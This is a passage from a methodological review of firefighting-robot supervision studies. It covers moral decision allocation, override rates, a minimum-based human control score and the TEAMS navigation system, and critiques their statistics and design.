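In the Delft rescue experiment, participants could read whom the robot would save but could not change its choice. By contrast, the 72 participants in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) supervised simulated firefighting robots and could take decisions away from them at any time. The researchers recorded how often participants did so, tested their awareness and asked about perceived control. They reported the last two only as parts of one combined score, which makes it hard to tell whether explanations affected either.

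### Dividing moral decisions by a formula

Each participant supervised two robots, Brutus and Titus, one after the other, in burning office buildings on a computer screen. The robots searched 14 offices for victims and put out fires. Each task took up to 15 minutes and involved moral decisions, such as whether the robot should evacuate people or extinguish the fire first, and whether firefighters should enter the building to rescue someone with critical injuries.

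The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. It passed decisions above a threshold to the participant and made the others itself. Participants could overrule this allocation in either direction. The arrangement resembles the triage design in which the agent and the professional divided the patients.

The researchers based their formulas for moral sensitivity on a survey in which 54 people rated firefighting situations. For sending firefighters in to rescue someone, the formula is

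sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building may collapse) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold).

If the building may collapse in 40 minutes, the victim is close to the source of the fire and the temperature is above the threshold, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00 − 0.48 = 3.99. The less autonomous robot had a sensitivity threshold of 3.5, so it would leave this decision to the participant. The more autonomous robot had a threshold of 5.0, so it would decide for itself. With only 15 minutes left, the sensitivity would be 5.24 and both robots would leave the decision to the participant. Over the whole experiment, the less autonomous robot left 71 per cent of decisions to the participant and the more autonomous one left 19 per cent.

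Both robots always stated the options, who would decide and the estimated sensitivity. Three groups of 24 people differed in what else they saw:

- No additional information.
- Feature attribution: a chart of how much each fact, such as the time left, contributed to the estimated sensitivity.
- Possible consequences: the good and bad results that each option might have. For instance, the fire might spread if the robot evacuated people first, and falling debris might block the exit if it extinguished the fire first.

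Unlike the consequential explanations in Delft, the list of possible consequences covered both options and did not show which one the robot would choose. It could help a supervisor foresee a decision's possible results, but it did little to make the robot more predictable.

### More overrides when robots listed consequences

People who saw possible consequences overrode the robots' allocations more often than people who saw feature attributions or no additional information. The p-value was about .015 for each comparison, and a strict correction for testing three pairs of groups would raise both to nearly .05. The paper compares ranks and doesn't report the average override rate for each type of explanation, so it is hard to say how large the effect is in practice.

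A second analysis shows that the extra overrides were mainly decisions that people took from the robot, rather than decisions they handed to it. Its p-value (p < .0001) makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis treats the decisions (about 1,900, judging by its statistics) as independent although they came from only 72 people.

Verhagen and colleagues also report that the effect grew as decisions became more sensitive. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took over a larger share of decisions when sensitivity exceeded 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such rise. The researchers saw this pattern in a chart that sorts decisions into bins by sensitivity, with an average of about 25 decisions per bin, but did not test it.

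The researchers conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility when robots explain consequences. Interviews with 22 participants provide some support. People who saw consequences cited responsibility or human control five times as a reason for taking over, those who saw feature attributions did so four times, and those with no additional information never did. One person who saw consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". However, the difference between five and four is too small to explain why consequences led to more overrides than feature attributions did.

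There are at least two other possible reasons. A list of what could go wrong may make a decision look more serious. It also gives people much of the information they need to make the decision themselves, whereas a chart of what made the situation sensitive does not show what to do about it. The questionnaire included a direct question about how responsible people felt, but the paper does not compare the answers between the three groups.

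### What an override says about control

Counting overrides avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, because nobody has to remember or interpret a feeling. But the count only measures how often people use their power to intervene. A supervisor who agrees with every allocation has as much power as one who rejects half of them, and may feel just as much in control. A supervisor who never intervenes may have checked and approved every decision, or may not have been paying attention.

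To separate these cases, researchers need a standard for when a supervisor should have intervened. Verhagen and colleagues used a sensitivity of 4.2, the point at which people in their survey began to feel uncomfortable about a robot deciding. By this standard, participants should have taken over every decision between 4.2 and 5.0 that the more autonomous robot assigned to itself. On average they took over only 27 per cent, with large differences between people. But the threshold is a survey average, and the researchers acknowledge that no threshold is objectively correct. Some participants may have left these decisions to the robot because they thought it would decide well.

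It is also unclear whether the extra overrides improved the rescue. The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they rescued (p = .14), but most participants rescued everyone, so better decisions could have raised that share only slightly.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked five experts how to measure control in such teams. Two thought that missed interventions matter much more than unnecessary ones. On that view, the best measure is the hit rate, the percentage of necessary interventions that the supervisor makes.

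The hit rate can mislead when researchers use it alone, as the rate of rejecting bad advice could in the convoy experiments. Suppose a robot keeps ten decisions for itself, four of which the supervisor ought to make. If she takes over three of those four and leaves the rest, her hit rate is 75 per cent. A colleague who takes over all ten without reading anything has a hit rate of 100 per cent, though six of his interventions are unnecessary and he loses the time the robot was supposed to save.

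According to Verhagen, the experts also wanted to know why a supervisor had missed an intervention. If she was overloaded, the robot may need to send fewer messages, and if she did not realise that the decision was morally sensitive, she may need more training. A log of overrides does not show which of these happened, so Verhagen recommends interviewing people afterwards. Experience may also influence people's interventions, and *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examines its effect in simulated missions.

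Overrides can also be too rare to compare between groups. In *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024), 40 people supervised Brutus in a similar task. Half saw a bar chart of what had made a decision sensitive, and the other half read the same information as text. The text group intervened 1.10 times on average and the chart group 0.80 times, but most people in both groups never intervened (the median was zero).

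Pietroianu concludes that text can enhance supervision, but the data do not support this. The thesis reports no significance test for interventions, and the averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about .46. The two groups also differed from the start. Thirteen of the 20 readers had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with one of the 20 chart users, and the readers were more inclined to trust technology. The study did not measure awareness or perceived control.

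### A control score that depends on its lowest part

Verhagen and colleagues measured meaningful human control with a method from research on automated driving. They scaled five measures to run from 0 to 1 and combined them as follows:

min(min(min(a, b), min(c, d)), e)

| Part | What it represents | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Perceived control | Seven statements adapted from the triage questionnaire |
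| b | Awareness of the situation | Freeze-probe questions, such as how many victims the team had rescued |
| c | Awareness of the robot | Freeze-probe questions, such as which victim the robot had found in a certain office |
| d | Interaction with the robot | Share of allocations that the person accepted or overrode correctly, by the researchers' standard |
| e | Understanding of moral responsibility | Two ratings of how responsible the participant and the robot were for bad outcomes |

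The nested brackets reduce to the lowest of the five numbers. The reasoning is that strength in one part cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, a supervisor who knows exactly what the robot is doing still lacks control if she never intervenes when she should.

The price is that the score ignores any change in the other four parts. Each participant answered eight questions about the situation and eight about the robot per task. Suppose that without an explanation a supervisor gets five of each right, and with an explanation she gets seven:

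| Part | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| a: Perceived control | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b: Awareness of the situation | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| c: Awareness of the robot | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| d: Interaction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| e: Responsibility | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Combined score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Her awareness has improved by 25 percentage points on both tests, but her combined score is the same because perceived control is still the lowest part. Likewise, if she gets only three of the eight questions about the robot right, her combined score is 0.375 however much her perceived control rises.

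Changes can also cancel out. Suppose an explanation raises the supervisor's awareness of the robot from 0.50 to 0.75 but lowers her perceived control from 0.75 to 0.50, because she has more to read. If the other three parts stay above 0.50, the combined score is 0.50 both times, even though she is better informed and feels less in control.

In the experiment, explanations did not significantly change the combined score (p = .17). They may still have changed awareness, perceived control or the relationship between the two. The appendix lists the questions and reports checks on the groups and the order of tasks, but neither the appendix nor the main text compares awareness or perceived control separately.

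The result is still somewhat informative. In about 59 per cent of cases, the lowest part was one of the two awareness tests, most often the one for awareness of the robot. A large gain in awareness across all participants would therefore probably have raised the average score, but a moderate gain could easily have gone unnoticed with 24 people per explanation.

Perceived control was the lowest part in 12 of 50 cases when people saw possible consequences, compared with 8 of 48 when they saw feature attributions and 8 of 49 when they saw no additional information (counts derived from the reported percentages). Verhagen and colleagues suggest that taking over more decisions was mentally demanding. But the difference is only four cases, and perceived control can become the lowest part because the other parts have risen.

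The awareness questions were also poorly suited to testing explanations of consequences. Many were about locations, numbers of victims or the rule for allocating decisions, which a list of consequences would not reveal. Only one was about what the robot would do next. For some of the others, participants had to say what they should decide in an imagined situation, which tests knowledge of firefighting guidelines more than the ability to predict what a robot will do.

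Like the triage original, the questionnaire on perceived control had no direct question about feeling in control. Even a separate comparison of these ratings would therefore measure perceived control only indirectly.

Verhagen's dissertation recommends comparing all the parts instead of relying on the combined score, and gives an example with two operators. One understands the robot and her responsibility well but is too overloaded to intervene, so she scores 0 overall. The other is inexperienced and scores 2 each on understanding, intervening and responsibility. The overloaded operator has the lower combined score but may be easier to help, because only her ability to intervene needs to improve. The same comparison would show how explanations affected awareness and perceived control, and it would not require a new experiment because the researchers already collected the data.

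### More control over the less autonomous robot

The combined score was higher with the less autonomous robot (50.6 per cent) than with the more autonomous one (46.9 per cent, p < .05). People also trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral qualities such as sincerity, and agreed more with how it allocated decisions. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous robot, as the triage professionals did.

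The way the researchers scored interaction may explain part of the difference in the combined score. A participant who never changed the allocations got a perfect interaction score with the less autonomous robot, but with the more autonomous one lost points for every decision above 4.1 that the robot kept. Interaction was the lowest part of the combined score in 14 of 74 cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1 of 73 with the other.

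Perceived control shows the opposite pattern. It was the lowest-scoring part in 19 of 73 cases with the less autonomous robot and in 9 of 74 with the more autonomous one. Having to make more decisions may have given people less of an overview and more time pressure, both of which lower the perceived control score in this questionnaire. People may have had more say in what happened while scoring lower on perceived control, but only the separate ratings could confirm this.

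Only 38 of the 72 participants (53 per cent) noticed the difference between the robots, even though one robot left them almost four times as many decisions as the other. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. A split of 22 to 11 could be due to chance (p ≈ .08), so the evidence that people want more involvement comes mainly from the ratings of trust and agreement.

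Many people missed the difference, which suggests that they do not keep close track of how many decisions they make themselves. They may have been busy with the rescue, or the power to override may have made the two robots feel alike. In either case, a rating at the end of a task might not reflect a large change in how much people decide.

### TEAMS: choosing between three destinations

Simulations leave out much of what makes firefighting robots hard to supervise, such as slow controls and a camera that shows little through smoke, so Verhagen's dissertation also describes a test with a small physical robot and a system called TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching). Firefighters wanted help with steering, but they also wanted to keep explicit control over where the robot went and were content to identify victims and obstacles themselves.

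With TEAMS, the supervisor and the robot take turns:

1. The supervisor looks at the camera image and a live map, and marks any victims, doors and obstacles she sees.
2. The robot rates every spot within range. It considers how long the journey would take, how cluttered the path is, and how close the spot is to the things she has marked.
3. It proposes the three spots with the highest ratings.
4. She chooses one, and the robot drives there by itself, avoiding known obstacles.

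The ratings come from 22 rules that approximate firefighters' reasoning. One rule gives a spot a very high rating if the robot can reach it quickly and both a door and a victim are nearby. To explain its proposals, the robot displays the ratings on a map and compares the three best and three worst spots on a chart of the factors behind their ratings. The supervisor can hide parts of this information.

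The TEAMS supervisor sees within minutes what her input changes and can then add to it. If she marks a door at the end of a corridor, for example, the spots around it may become more attractive, and she can see this in the next set of proposals. In the triage study, people stated their values once and felt that this gave them no control. However, the TEAMS supervisor can choose only from the three proposals and cannot take over the steering.

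### Four users and 26 viewers

Four people tried both TEAMS and a joystick in mock buildings made of moving boxes, with waste bins for victims and books for obstacles. Each building had four rooms and six victims. The users sat facing away from it and had up to 15 minutes with each system. Verhagen blurred the camera image to imitate smoke. The median results were:

| | Joystick | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
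| Rooms explored (of 4) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Victims found (of 6) | 4.5 | 2 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |

All four said that they had more control with TEAMS and that it was easier to exercise, although they explored fewer rooms. One said "it felt like the robot and I were helping each other". But two felt restricted by the choice of three destinations, and one of them complained about being able to take only small steps.

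In the aircraft experiment by Berberian and colleagues, people felt less agency with each step that automation took over. TEAMS users felt the opposite, probably because of problems with driving the robot by joystick. The joystick moved the robot in fixed steps, extra presses queued up, and two users noticed a lag in the camera image. One user found driving frustrating because the robot often did not end up where they wanted it. TEAMS took over the steering but got the robot to the place the user had chosen. This fits the laboratory finding that people feel more agency when the outcome matches their goal.

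A further 26 people watched screen recordings of both systems and rated them from the operator's point of view. Their verdict was very different:

| Average rating | Joystick | TEAMS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's workload (0–100) | 38.6 | 49.6 | < .001 |
| Operator's awareness (SART) | 22.4 | 19.3 | .004 |
| Usability (0–100) | 64.6 | 47.0 | < .001 |
| Trust in the robot's performance (0–7) | 5.8 | 5.5 | .43 |

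Sixteen viewers wrote that the joystick seemed easier or more intuitive, or gave the operator more control. Verhagen reports that they preferred it overall. The average preference of +1.31 would mean the opposite on the scale the dissertation describes, but the written comments suggest that this description reverses the scale.

Viewers rated the operator's awareness rather than their own, so their ratings measure knowledge even less directly than ordinary self-ratings do. Viewers who saw a crowded screen may also have rated the demands on the operator's attention higher, which lowers the SART score, without thinking that the operator understood less. Neither group took a freeze-probe test, so the study cannot show whether TEAMS improved awareness.

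Viewers of the recordings could not feel how slowly the robot responded, which was the main problem with the joystick. The recordings also showed the researchers at the controls, and one viewer remarked that the operator had made steering look easy. Verhagen concludes that videos rated by non-experts are a poor substitute for trying out a robot in person.

That is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. The four users had watched a ten-minute introduction to TEAMS and practised before they started. They filled in questionnaires too, but Verhagen used the answers only to guide the interviews, so we cannot compare their ratings with the viewers'. With only four users, one or two unusual people could also have strongly influenced the results.

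A firefighting expert who watched the same recordings agreed with the four users. The expert had steered such robots and knew how hard it is to steer them by camera in smoke. This suggests that experience with the task matters as well as the medium, although it is one person's opinion. The expert thought three proposals would not always be enough and recommended letting operators take full manual control when needed.

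The viewers were right that exploring with TEAMS was slower. Each recording covered half a building and ran at 1.6 times normal speed. The joystick recording lasted 3 minutes 8 seconds and the TEAMS recording 5 minutes 16 seconds, so the researchers themselves needed about five minutes with the joystick and more than eight with TEAMS. Inexperience was therefore not the only reason for the slow exploration. In a fire, a supervisor might accept a few crashes to find victims sooner, unless a crash could leave the robot stranded.

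### Why the test cannot isolate explanations

With TEAMS, unlike with the joystick, the robot drives itself and suggests where to go, and the supervisor has more information and more to do on the screen. People also know joysticks from computer games but had never used TEAMS. Any of these differences could have affected workload, awareness or the feeling of control, whether or not the robot explained anything.

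The interviews suggest that users valued the proposals and the autonomous driving more than the explanations. Two of the four users said they hardly used the chart comparing the best and worst destinations.

In a fairer test, everyone would use TEAMS, but only half would see the ratings and the chart. Both groups would then have the same robot, the same three proposals and the same practice. Comparing TEAMS with a joystick would still help decide which system to buy, but it would not isolate the effect of the ratings and the chart.

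Such a test would also need suitable projection questions. A supervisor who has just chosen a destination knows where the robot will go next, with or without an explanation. Researchers could instead pause the task and ask her which spots the robot would propose if she marked a door in the corridor, or if an obstacle blocked the shortest path. To answer, she would need to understand how the robot rates destinations, which could also help her steer it towards the rooms she wants to search.
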